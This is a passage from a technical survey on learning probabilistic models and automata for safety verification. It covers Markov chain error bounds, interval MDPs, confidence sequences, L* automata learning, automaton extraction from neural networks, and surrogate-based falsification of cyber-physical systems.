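To see why, let $E(t)$ be the largest difference, over all undecided starting states, between the two chains' probabilities of reaching the target within $t$ steps. Replacing one chain by the other for the first $\ell$ steps changes the result by at most $\ell\eta$. By then, the run is decided with probability at least $\text{Cond}_\ell$, and the chains agree about decided runs. Otherwise, the remaining difference is at most $E(t-\ell)$. Therefore

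$$E(t) \le \ell\eta + (1-\text{Cond}_\ell)\,E(t-\ell).$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $\ell\eta$ times the series $1 + (1-\text{Cond}_\ell) + (1-\text{Cond}_\ell)^2 + \dots$, which adds up to $1/\text{Cond}_\ell$.

For the crash example, the bound is 0.00018/0.0002 = 0.9, twice the actual difference of 0.45. The approximate bisimulation bound described earlier multiplies the error per step by the average number of steps until the run is decided. This gives 0.00009 × 5,000 = 0.45, which equals the actual difference.

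Good conditioning keeps errors from growing, but they can be large to begin with. With 200 file openings, the standard error of the office agent's leak rate once a file is open is about 0.007, more than three times the 0.002 probability of a leak in a whole run.

### One guarantee for many properties

The conditioning bound makes it possible to learn a chain first and choose the questions later. Bazille and colleagues' algorithm runs the system until some state occurs twice, restarts it, and repeats. It then fits a smoothed chain, with $\alpha$ small enough that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the statistical error. From this chain it computes $B$, the largest value of $\ell/\text{Cond}_\ell$ over all possible targets. (The learned chain can supply $B$ because the bound treats the two chains alike.)

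The theorem then requires enough visits to every state: $(1.1B)^2$ times as many as it would take to estimate that state's transition probabilities to within $\varepsilon$. Write $\gamma(A,\varphi)$ for the probability that a run of the true chain $A$ satisfies the property $\varphi$, and $\hat A$ for the learned chain. Then for every property $\varphi$ in computation tree logic (CTL),

$$\Pr\big(|\gamma(A,\varphi) - \gamma(\hat A,\varphi)| > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta.$$

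CTL covers questions such as whether the run ever enters a state from which recovery is impossible. Whether recovery is possible depends only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities. Once the checker has found the states from which it is impossible, the rest is an ordinary reachability problem. The theorem doesn't cover a property with a probability threshold inside it, such as "the run enters a state from which failure has a probability above 1%". If a state's true probability of failure is at the threshold, even a tiny error can change whether that state counts.

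Linear temporal logic (LTL) can describe any pattern along a run. Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee a small error for all LTL properties at once unless it finds the probabilities exactly. For example, suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.5 and the learned value is 0.501. The property "at most 50.05% of the first ten million tosses are heads" has a probability of about 0.999 for the true coin and 0.001 for the learned one. Any smaller error in the learned value would produce a similar gap over enough tosses.

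For a single LTL property that the analyst chooses in advance, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives a method for finding a nearly optimal strategy. The method requires the system's recurrence time $T$, which is roughly the number of steps after which a run has very probably settled into its permanent behaviour. It estimates each transition probability to within $\varepsilon/(|S|\,T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With ten states, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each estimate must be accurate to within one in a million, and the strategy may still fall short of the best one by up to $6\varepsilon$, or 0.06.

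The CTL theorem depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the system is a Markov chain over the recorded states. The confidential-file agent did not satisfy this when the state was just its last action. The second is that the analyst knows every possible transition, though not its probability. Bazille and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for engineers who designed the system and lack only its error rates. It is much harder to justify for language-model agents, to which ProbGuard applies bounds of this kind.

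The usual alternative is to assume that no possible transition has a probability below some $p_{\min}$. About $3/p_{\min}$ visits to a state are then enough to be 95% sure of seeing any particular transition out of it, or 3,000 visits for $p_{\min} = 0.001$. But in a safety check, assuming that value rules out every failure step rarer than one in 1,000. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that without one of these two assumptions, guarantees about unlimited runs are impossible in general, because a finite sample can't exclude an extremely unlikely transition.

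The statistics behind the CTL theorem are also in doubt. Its stopping rule uses the Chen bound, but Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) write in *What Are the Odds?* that it is unclear how this bound follows from the literature and whether it is correct. The published proof also bounds the error of each transition separately and then treats that as a bound on the sum of the errors, which is too optimistic for states with many successors. In 1,000 repetitions on each of two small systems, the error stayed within the limit 999 and 995 times, while the guarantee required 950. But these repetitions tested only the failure-before-restart question, for which the chain just reproduces the raw count.

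### What rare states and rare failures cost

Bazille and colleagues measured how many recorded steps their method needs for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence:

| System | States | Transitions | Steps for one failure question | Steps for all CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 4 | 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
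| 5 | 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

Covering all CTL properties takes three to eight times as many steps for most of the systems, but about 1,350 times as many for system 4. It has nine components that fail and get repaired, and all nine are almost never broken at once. The learner must visit that state many times to answer questions about what happens after it. System 5 has 200 times as many transitions as system 4 but needs far fewer steps, because it visits all its states equally often.

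A better estimator would not remove the need for long recordings. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) proves a lower limit on how long a single recording must be to estimate the probabilities, and a known method nearly achieves that limit. The required length depends on how often the system visits its rarest state and how quickly its starting state stops affecting its later behaviour. If a system is in some state once in a million steps, 1,000 visits take about a billion steps.

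The error bounds in these experiments are also far too large for rare failures. If an agent fails in one run in 10,000, a program that ignores the traces and always returns zero is off by only 0.0001. It would easily meet an error bound of 0.1 or 0.01 while missing the failure altogether.

A useful estimate here would need an error of around 0.00005, half the failure probability. The formula for plain counting gives about 740 million runs for this error at 95% confidence. That formula covers the worst case, a probability near 1/2, so it gives far more runs than rare events need. With an interval designed for counts, about 150,000 runs are enough for similar accuracy. About 15 of them would fail, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 failures in 10,000 runs.

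### Ranges instead of single numbers

For the interval Markov chains described earlier, the checker computes the lowest and highest reachability probabilities that the ranges allow, so the verdict accounts for the uncertainty about each transition. To find the highest, it uses a version of value iteration. In each state, it first gives every successor its minimum probability, then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous successors, up to their maximums. If both results are below the safety limit, the system passes, and if both are above, it fails. If the limit lies between them, the analyst needs more data.

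In its original 1,000 runs, the office agent opened the file 200 times and leaked it twice. The analyst wants 95% confidence overall, so each of the two estimates may have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. For probabilities near 0 or 1, Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every probability that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. It gives a range of 0.17 to 0.23 for opening the file and 0.0008 to 0.040 for leaking it once it is open. Multiplying these ranges puts the probability that a run leaks the file between about 0.0001 and 0.009. The company's limit of 0.005 is inside this range, so the data don't show whether the agent meets it.

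Direct counting gave a narrower range, from 0.0002 to 0.007, because the interval chain combines the worst cases of two separate estimates. But the interval chain lets analysts estimate the effects of changes. If a new access rule halved the rate of file openings, the highest leak probability would be 0.115 × 0.040 = 0.0046. The agent would then meet the limit, assuming it behaves as before once a file is open.

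Ranges also reveal poor conditioning. Suppose that 12,000 recorded steps of the crash example contain one crash and one safe stop. The 95% range for the probability of each outcome at a given step is about 0.000002 to 0.00046. Although this range looks very precise, the probability of ever crashing could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.995. A frequency chain would have returned 0.5 without indicating that this estimate is almost uninformative.

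For a transition that never occurred, the interval starts at zero. If none of the 200 open files had leaked, the interval for that step would be 0 to about 0.02, and the analyst would not have to choose an $\alpha$. But the intervals cover only the error from limited data. They don't correct a poor state abstraction, and a transition missing from the model has no interval.

In an interval MDP, each action in a state has its own probability ranges, and the checker searches for the worst combination of strategy and probabilities. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the idea to work on interval Markov chains in formal methods and on similar models in AI. The model checkers PRISM and Storm now support interval MDPs.

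Much of the recent progress comes from tighter ranges. Most earlier methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which would put the office agent's highest leak probability at 0.028 instead of 0.009. Meggendorfer and colleagues also use the structure of the model. A state with two successors needs one estimate instead of two, and a state from which failure is certain or impossible needs none. Together, their changes reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 100.

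### Checking the result too often

Many analysts compute an interval, find it too wide, collect more runs and compute it again. But a 95% interval is valid for a sample size the analyst fixed beforehand, not for one chosen because the interval looked good. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19% rather than 5%.

Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in six of the seven published procedures for MDPs that they list, and conclude that it invalidates those six procedures' correctness proofs. They also prove that if the allowed error is small enough, then for some true probabilities, someone who keeps checking the standard intervals forever is certain to eventually get one that doesn't contain the true probability.

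A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that are all correct at the same time with probability at least $1-\delta$. One way to build it is to imagine, for each candidate value $q$ of a transition probability, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on every next step at odds that are fair if $q$ is the true value. If $q$ is the true value, the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The method therefore discards $q$ once the money reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 units for 95% confidence. The remaining values form the current interval, and the analyst can look at it after every step and stop at any time.

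Valid intervals of this kind are slightly wider than a single interval for the same data. Even so, Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, because the older procedures wasted data in other ways.

A company that checks its agent's leak rate every week faces the same problem. If it releases the agent in the first week that the upper limit falls below 0.005, the release depends partly on luck.

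### Learned chains against direct sampling

All these guarantees assume the states are known. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the learner also had to find the states by merging recorded histories, and direct sampling of the system was more accurate. They gave each method between 30 seconds and 30 minutes and measured the error as a fraction of the true probability. The learned chains did well on random systems with eight states but could be far off for larger ones. For some systems, the error rose and fell as the learner received more data. An analyst who doesn't know the true probability can't tell which of these results to trust.

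These results don't contradict the theorem that the fitted chain repeats the raw failure frequency, because the theorem compares the two methods on the same traces. Given equal time, direct sampling collects more runs, since the learner spends some of its time merging states. The theorem also doesn't cover some of the benchmark questions. For example, the leader-election question, where the learned chains smoothed over the jumps, falls outside it because that question has a step limit.

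In the benchmark based on the *brp* protocol, where the learned chains gave a probability of zero, the event was so rare that direct sampling was ineffective too. This result is therefore no evidence that direct sampling is better than learning for rare failures. Wang and colleagues (2018) suggest combining learning with importance sampling, but leave this to future work.

The 2018 paper also tests a protocol for signing contracts, in which the exchange can end unfairly for either party. In one configuration, the true probability of an unfair outcome was 0.516 for party A and 0.484 for party B. Direct sampling gave 0.505 and 0.472. The learned chain gave 0.496 and 0.504. Its errors were only about 0.02, but they reversed which party appeared to be at greater risk. Similar errors could reverse the ranking of two designs.

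The case for learning a model is stronger when the system is an MDP and the analyst wants the worst result under any strategy. Counting runs only measures results under the strategy that the system followed during recording. Some methods search for the worst case without building a model, but according to Meggendorfer and colleagues, one of them needs an astronomical number of samples for a useful bound, and another requires a quantity that is as hard to compute as the answer itself. Methods that learn an interval MDP often handle models with tens of thousands of transitions.

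## Learning an automaton by querying the system

ALERGIA and the counting methods use only the traces the analyst has already collected. An analyst who can restart the system and choose its inputs can instead use a program to choose which run to try next. The classic example is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton on the assumption that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Network protocols and machine controllers usually behave this way, but an office agent normally doesn't, because its language model picks words partly at random and can answer the same email differently each time.

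### How L* works

Take a small controller with two inputs, $a$ and $b$. As soon as a $b$ comes directly after an $a$, the controller switches to an unsafe mode and stays there. The learning program doesn't know this, but it can ask two kinds of question:

- An output query gives a sequence of inputs and asks what the system outputs at the end of it.
- An equivalence query gives a complete automaton, the hypothesis, and asks whether it agrees with the system on every possible sequence. If it doesn't, the answer includes a mismatch, which is a sequence on which the two differ. (The literature calls this a counterexample too.)

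L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row is a sequence of inputs, and each column is a way of continuing it. Sequences with identical rows count as the same state. For the small controller, learning goes like this:

1. The program asks for the output after no input, after $a$ and after $b$. All three are safe, so the hypothesis has a single state and is never unsafe.
2. It asks an equivalence query. The answer is no, with the mismatch $ab$.
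3. It adds a column for "another $b$". The row for $a$ now differs from the row for no input, so $a$ leads to a second state.
4. It tries each input from the new state. The row for $aa$ is the same as the row for $a$, but $ab$ has a new row and leads to a third state.
5. It tries each input from the third state and finds no new rows. The table is now closed, meaning that every state's next steps lead to known states. The program reads off the transitions and asks a second equivalence query, and this time the answer is yes.

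| Inputs so far | Output now | Output after another $b$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | safe | safe | Start |
| $a$ | safe | unsafe | Armed |
| $b$ | safe | safe | Start |
| $aa$ | safe | unsafe | Armed |
| $ab$ | unsafe | unsafe | Unsafe |
| $aba$ | unsafe | unsafe | Unsafe |
| $abb$ | unsafe | unsafe | Unsafe |

Filling the whole table takes 11 different sequences, but prior knowledge can reduce this number. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes systems in which every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden, so the program can fill in those cells without running them. If the analyst knew that the unsafe mode was permanent, four of the 11 sequences would be unnecessary, because they continue $ab$.

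L* is efficient as long as someone answers its queries. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) state in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* that if a finite automaton can describe the system exactly, L* finds the smallest such automaton in a number of steps polynomial in its size and in the length of the longest mismatch. But in the example, every output query before the first equivalence query supported the conclusion that the controller is never unsafe, and without the mismatch $ab$, the final model would have been one in which the controller is never unsafe.

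### Tests in place of equivalence queries

No real system can answer an equivalence query, so the analyst runs a set of tests instead and accepts the hypothesis if it predicts every output correctly. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) notes that for any finite set of tests, some machine passes them all and still differs from the hypothesis. For example, a machine could behave like the hypothesis for the length of the longest test and become unsafe one step later. The learned automaton therefore has no stronger guarantee than the tests provide.

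One kind of guarantee limits the size of the system. The W-method, which dates from the 1970s, builds its tests from the hypothesis. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write the set of tests as

$$T = C \cdot \Sigma^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

Each test joins three input sequences, one from each of the sets $C$, $\Sigma^{\le k+1}$ and $W$, in that order. $C$ contains a sequence leading to each state of the hypothesis, $\Sigma^{\le k+1}$ contains every sequence of up to $k+1$ inputs, and $W$ contains, for any two states of the hypothesis, a sequence on which their outputs differ. If the system passes all the tests and has at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis, the two are equivalent.

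For the finished controller, $C$ is {none, $a$, $ab$} and $W$ is {none, $b$}. With $k = 0$, this gives the 11 sequences already in the table, so L* has shown without further tests that no other machine with three states or fewer fits the data. For the first hypothesis, which has one state, the only tests with $k = 0$ are $a$ and $b$. The unsafe controller passes both, but it fails $ab$, which is among the tests with $k = 1$.

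The analyst has to choose $k$ without knowing how many states the system has. Increasing $k$ by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs, so the total grows exponentially with $k$.

Recent work reduces the testing needed or extends the tests to other systems. Kocsis and colleagues derive complete test suites for non-deterministic automata, in which the same input can lead to several states, and for automata whose transitions carry integer weights. For systems in which an error is followed only by more errors, such as a network connection that stays closed, Kruger and colleagues cut each test off after the first error. If the analyst also knows which sequences cause errors, many tests can stop earlier. In a toy version of a security protocol, this reduces seven tests to one. Learning became about ten times faster with limited knowledge about errors and several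 orders of magnitude faster with detailed knowledge.

The shortened tests keep their guarantee only for systems whose errors persist. If a server reports an error but then carries out the next command, the tests would stop just before the fault appeared.

### Random tests and a hidden code

The other kind of guarantee is a PAC guarantee, which comes from random tests. As with leak-free runs of the office agent, $m$ random tests all miss an error rate above $\varepsilon$ with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The program may need several equivalence queries, so a common rule assigns half of the permitted failure probability $\delta$ to the first query, a quarter to the second, and so on. The first query then needs

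$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tests. For an error of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, this is about 3,700.

Suppose a controller has ten inputs and switches to an unsafe mode when it receives one particular six-symbol code. L* starts with a one-state automaton that is never unsafe. If each random test consists of six inputs, it has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the code, so 3,700 tests have about a 0.4% chance of finding it. In the other 99.6% of cases, the analyst ends up with the initial automaton and a valid guarantee of "at most 0.1% error with 95% confidence".

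The guarantee is true, since the automaton is wrong on only one in a million random sequences. But it applies only to inputs drawn at random, and someone who knows the code can trigger the unsafe mode every time.

Finding the code with 95% probability takes about 3 million random tests. Trying all one million six-symbol sequences is certain to find it, but the analyst would have to know that six symbols are enough. The controller has seven states, one for each number of correct symbols from zero to five and one for the unsafe mode. An analyst who starts from the one-state hypothesis needs $k = 6$ to cover the controller with the W-method, which means testing 10 million sequences of seven inputs.

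The wording of a PAC guarantee also doesn't show how many tests were run. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the Okamoto bound from plain counting, which is more conservative and requires about 1.8 million tests for the same error and confidence. That many tests would find the code 84% of the time.

Changing the test distribution can help more than adding tests. If the analyst correctly suspects that the code uses only three particular symbols, there are only 729 possible codes, and 3,700 random tests over those symbols will find the right one with a probability of over 99%. This requires a good guess about where the danger is.

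### A printer controller that needed special tests

Ordinary software also contains hard-to-find sequences that nobody hid on purpose. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, learned a model of the program that switches Océ printers and copiers between statuses such as idle, standby and running. The program has 77 inputs. Their learning software built hypotheses easily, but none of the existing test methods they tried could find mismatches for all of them. A mismatch six inputs long is one of $77^6$, or about 200 billion, sequences, and trying them all at a millisecond per test would take about seven years.

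They therefore wrote a new test method that chooses its endings more carefully and needs only about three tests to confirm a state. The learned model was still incomplete, because the controller behaves differently if it receives a certain input eight times in a row during start-up, and the tests never included that sequence. Smeenk and colleagues found this by examining a model based on the program's own design. They first supplied the missing sequence by hand, then automated the search by drawing more of the tests from a small group of inputs that matter during start-up.

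The final model had 3,410 states and took 114 hypotheses and about 60 million queries to learn. Another eight hours of testing found no mismatch. This testing did not prove that the model was complete, but Smeenk and colleagues also built a model directly from the code and proved the two equivalent. Ruling out just two additional states by testing alone would have taken roughly 4.7 billion tests ($3{,}410 \times 77^3 \times 3$), or 54 days at the same speed.

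### Automata from neural networks

A trained neural network can also answer output queries if it always gives the same answer to the same input. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of internal numbers after each symbol. Their networks classified sequences as valid or invalid.

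For equivalence queries, they used the network's internal values to build a second finite model, treating similar values as one state. A program compares this model with the L* hypothesis. When the two disagree on an input, the program runs the network on that input to see which is right. If the L* hypothesis is wrong, the program has found a mismatch between the hypothesis and the network. If the second model is wrong, the program splits one of that model's states and continues. Every mismatch found this way is genuine, but if the two models agree, they may still both be wrong about the network.

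The method found far more than random tests did. One network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses, with 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training examples. After 400 seconds, the automaton learned with random tests handled parentheses nested only two deep and agreed with the network on 87% of the training examples. The automaton learned with the new method handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98%. The new method also found an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepted, which the random tests missed.

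Another network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new mismatch in 400 seconds. However, the method ran out of time before it could learn a complete automaton for this network. After three minutes, its hypothesis had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can represent what this network learned.

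Many networks don't behave like any finite automaton, so L* may never finish on them. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a version of L* by Mayr and Yovine that limits the number of states and the length of the queries. It gives a PAC guarantee based on random tests.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) extended Weiss and colleagues' method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers they tested had a single layer and learned simple patterns of zeros and ones. For five of the seven patterns, the method recovered exactly the intended automaton in all three repetitions.

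The results for parity (whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones) show how an automaton can look perfect and still mislead. In two of three repetitions, the method returned the correct parity automaton. But the networks had learned parity only for sequences shorter than the 32 symbols used in training. Near the end of sequences of 100 symbols, the extracted automata predicted the networks' answers only about half the time, no better than chance. The method had stopped searching for mismatches before it reached the lengths at which the networks fail.

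In another experiment, the extracted automata were accurate and revealed a fault in the networks. Adriaensen and Maene trained networks only on valid examples. For the pattern "nothing but ones", the automata matched the networks' answers perfectly but lacked a state for sequences that already contain a zero. The training data included no such sequences, so the networks hadn't learned that one zero makes everything after it invalid. A commonly used accuracy score can miss this fault because it excludes a network's answers after the first symbol the network rejects.

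According to Adriaensen and Maene, the method in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from that network. They object that the automaton's states belong to the recurrent network, not the transformer. For a safety analysis, the recurrent network is another approximation whose errors the analyst has to bound.

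### Checking the property while learning

An analyst who only wants to know whether a network violates one safety property doesn't need a complete model first. Khmelnitsky and colleagues check each hypothesis against the property as soon as L* produces it:

1. If the hypothesis violates the property, the program replays the counterexample on the network, as in CEGAR. A real failure ends the search, and a spurious counterexample goes back to L* as a mismatch.
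2. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, the program runs random tests to look for sequences that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If it finds one, L* continues from there. If not, the program reports that the property holds.

Only one direction matters in the second step, because the hypothesis just has to be an over-approximation of the network.

In Khmelnitsky and colleagues' experiments, this procedure had advantages over random testing alone and over learning a complete model before checking it. It found short failures quickly. The failing path often contained a loop, which the analyst could repeat to produce a family of failures. Such a family suggests a systematic fault in the network rather than an isolated mistake.

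*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a related method that learns only the part of the network's behaviour that violates the requirement. If the learned automaton accepts any sequences, the network certainly violates the requirement, and the method returns real examples. If the automaton accepts none, the method gives only an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

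Both methods give reliable evidence of failure, but their evidence of safety comes from sampling. For the controller with the six-symbol code, the first hypothesis is never unsafe and so satisfies the property. The search then continues only if a random test happens to include the code.

### Proving completeness from the source code

If the source code is available, a model checker can do what the equivalence query was supposed to do. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening's method, described earlier, turns the learned automaton into conditions that a checker tests against the code. Each failed condition yields new traces for the next round of learning.

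The controller with the code shows why this can succeed where testing fails. The one-state automaton implies the condition "if the output is safe now, it will be safe after the next input". The checker searches for any values of the program's variables that break this condition, instead of guessing inputs from the beginning of a run. It finds a case in which five correct symbols are already stored and the sixth arrives.

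The checker must then determine whether the program can reach that situation. It searches a limited number of steps from the start, and here five are enough. If it can't settle the question within the limit, the method treats the behaviour as possible and adds it to the model. A limit that is too low can therefore produce spurious counterexamples, but it can't make the method miss a real failure.

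Jeppu and colleagues tested the method on 28 control programs, starting with 50 short random traces for each. For a program that manages a redundant pair of sensors, every condition held after four rounds of learning and about 17 minutes. A model learned from a million random inputs satisfied half of its conditions. For a scheduling program, the method finished in under three minutes, while the model learned from random inputs satisfied none of its conditions. These times depend on a suitable step limit for each program, which the researchers assumed the analyst already knew.

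Six of the state machines in these programs reached the ten-hour time limit. In most cases, the checker kept producing situations the program could never reach and had to eliminate them one by one. For part of an intersection's traffic-light controller, the learned automaton already matched every transition in the original design, but the checker had confirmed only 60% of the conditions when time ran out. Another program used memory and array operations that made even single steps slow to check, and the checker confirmed none of its conditions. After such a timeout, the analyst can still see which conditions remain unproved, whereas random tests that miss the six-symbol code end with a pass.

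## Surrogates for vehicles and controllers

The speeds and positions of cars, aircraft and industrial controllers change continuously, so analysts often model these systems with a surrogate instead of an automaton. They usually fit the surrogate to a simulator, because crashing real vehicles is expensive. This creates a gap between the surrogate and the simulator, which is the subject of most research, and another between the simulator and the vehicle.

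### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system violate a requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The inputs are the throttle and brake settings over time, and the car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Each run has a robustness value, the margin by which it meets the requirement. Here it is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds, so a negative value means a violation. The car reaches 119.6 with full throttle at the start and none later, but 120.2, a violation, with full throttle throughout.

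Some simulators take hours for a single run. At one hour each, 1,500 runs would take about two months, so it helps to do most of the searching on a surrogate. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a typical procedure, which their tool FlexiFal follows:

1. Run the simulator on random starting conditions and inputs, and record the results.
2. Fit a surrogate to the recordings, for example a neural network.
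3. Search the surrogate for an input that it predicts will violate the requirement.
4. Replay that input on the simulator. If the violation occurs there too, report it and stop.
5. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Exclude it from the search, or refit the surrogate with the new data, and return to step 3. Give up when the time runs out.

The replay in step 4 makes the reported failures trustworthy. Kundu and colleagues consider only deterministic systems, where the same input always gives the same result, so one replay is enough to check each counterexample. The office agent, which behaves randomly, could need 300. A poor surrogate wastes simulator runs on spurious counterexamples, but it can't produce a false report of a failure in the simulator.

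### The main kinds of surrogate

ARIsTEO uses system identification, fitting equations to recorded inputs and outputs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the version entered in a yearly competition for falsification tools. That version's surrogate predicts each output as a weighted sum of two earlier outputs and two earlier inputs. The first fit needs only one simulator run, and each spurious counterexample provides data for refining it.

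A simple linear formula like this can't represent complicated motion well. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, instead fit a linear model to a longer list of quantities computed from the state. If $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ the input and $g$ the function that computes the list, the surrogate is roughly

$$g(x_{t+1}) \approx A\,g(x_t) + B\,u_t,$$

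where the matrices $A$ and $B$ come from the data. The idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Because the model is linear, a program can calculate all the states it can reach and find the trajectory with the lowest robustness value. Bak and colleagues' tool, FReaK, then replays that trajectory on the simulator and refits the model if necessary. The optimisation can be slow. As Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, its difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of yes/no variables.

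FalCAuN learns a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output for every input, by querying the simulator much as L* does. To get a finite machine, it allows only a few input values. For the car, these are three throttle levels and two brake levels, which can change every two seconds. FalCAuN can check the same machine against several requirements, but it doesn't search throttle settings between those levels, and it ignores some of what happens between two observations. For this reason, the competition's validator could not confirm some of the violations FalCAuN reported.

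Another approach replaces only the controller. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), Shi, Yang and colleagues note that neural network controllers can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as classic linear ones. Their tool, Synthify, builds a short program from one or a few linear controllers to imitate the network, then searches for violations using the program instead of the network. When there are several requirements, it divides its search between those that are easy to violate and those for which it has not yet found a violation.

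### How many failures the tools find

The competition gives each tool ten searches per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulator runs in each. The table shows how many of the ten searches found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulator runs in the successful searches. The results for the first four methods come from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison. The last column shows Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' own method, in which a language model proposes inputs without a surrogate, with up to 100 runs per search.

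| Requirement | Random inputs | ARIsTEO | FalCAuN | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays at or below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (448) | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car stays below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays low | 10 (251) | 5 (397) | 0 | 10 (6.2) | 10 (4.7) |
| Last two cars in a line of five stay within 40 of each other | 10 (10.4) | 10 (27.9) | 10 (198) | 10 (3.6) | 10 (1.0) |
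| Levitating magnet settles near its target | 10 (38.6) | 4 (49.8) | no result | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| Steam condenser keeps its pressure in range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

FReaK was the best of the competition's tools on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared. If each run took an hour, FReaK would find the car speeding in about five hours, while 1,500 random runs found nothing. Random inputs almost never hold the throttle near its maximum for long enough. FalCAuN probably succeeds here because its few throttle levels include the maximum. But the teams chose their own input formats for these tests, so the table partly reflects those choices.

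Searching with a surrogate can also work less well than searching without one. In one part of the 2026 competition, all tools had to use the same input format. One requirement was that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. ARIsTEO found a violation after 8.5 simulator runs on average, compared with 74 for random inputs. But for the requirement in the table's second row, ARIsTEO found a violation in only four of ten searches, while random inputs found one in all ten. This may be because a single linear formula poorly describes a car that changes gear.

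The language model made the car speed on its first run because the prompt named the throttle and the speed. In a reasoning trace from one of the models tested, the solution is full throttle and no braking. GLLMPro, a similar tool that entered the 2026 competition, also found the speeding violation on its first run in all ten searches. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' method was the best or tied for the best on 14 of the 21 requirements, but it missed the magnet's failure in nine of ten searches, although random inputs triggered it every time.

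Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with the established tool PSY-TaLiRo on eight systems with neural controllers. With the same number of trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average, and it found a single violation 12.8 times faster.

### What an empty search shows

A neural network controls the steam condenser in the table, and the condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. In 2025, FReaK found a violation of this requirement in every search. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the condenser that year found a violation, although the condenser had not changed. An engineer who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that it was safe.

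The tools can miss a failure in several ways. The surrogate may predict safe behaviour in the region where the simulator fails, so nothing directs the search there. The input format may exclude the inputs that cause the failure, or the search may stop too early. In each case the tool reports only "no violation found", with no indication that it missed a failure.

The tool Part-X is meant to make such results more informative. It divides the possible inputs into regions, fits a Gaussian process (a surrogate that also gives the uncertainty of its predictions) to each, and uses these to calculate a 95% upper limit on the share of inputs that fail. In one part of the competition, this limit was zero for the condenser, although FReaK found violations in all ten searches.

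The limit was also zero for the second-gear requirement in the fixed input format, even though Part-X found violations in all ten searches. Random sampling took 74 runs on average to find a violation, so about 1.3% of all inputs must fail. The competition reports present these limits without analysing them. A limit of zero when failures have been confirmed shows that the surrogates' uncertainty estimate was wrong.

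### How a distance bound carries safety over

A surrogate can support a safety claim if the analyst has a limit on its error. Suppose a surrogate predicts a car's path past a parked lorry, and the path in the simulator never differs from the predicted one by more than 0.5 m. If the predicted path always stays at least 1.8 m from the lorry, the car in the simulator stays at least

$$1.8 - 0.5 = 1.3 \text{ m}$$

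away, by the same argument as for the approximate simulation relations described earlier.

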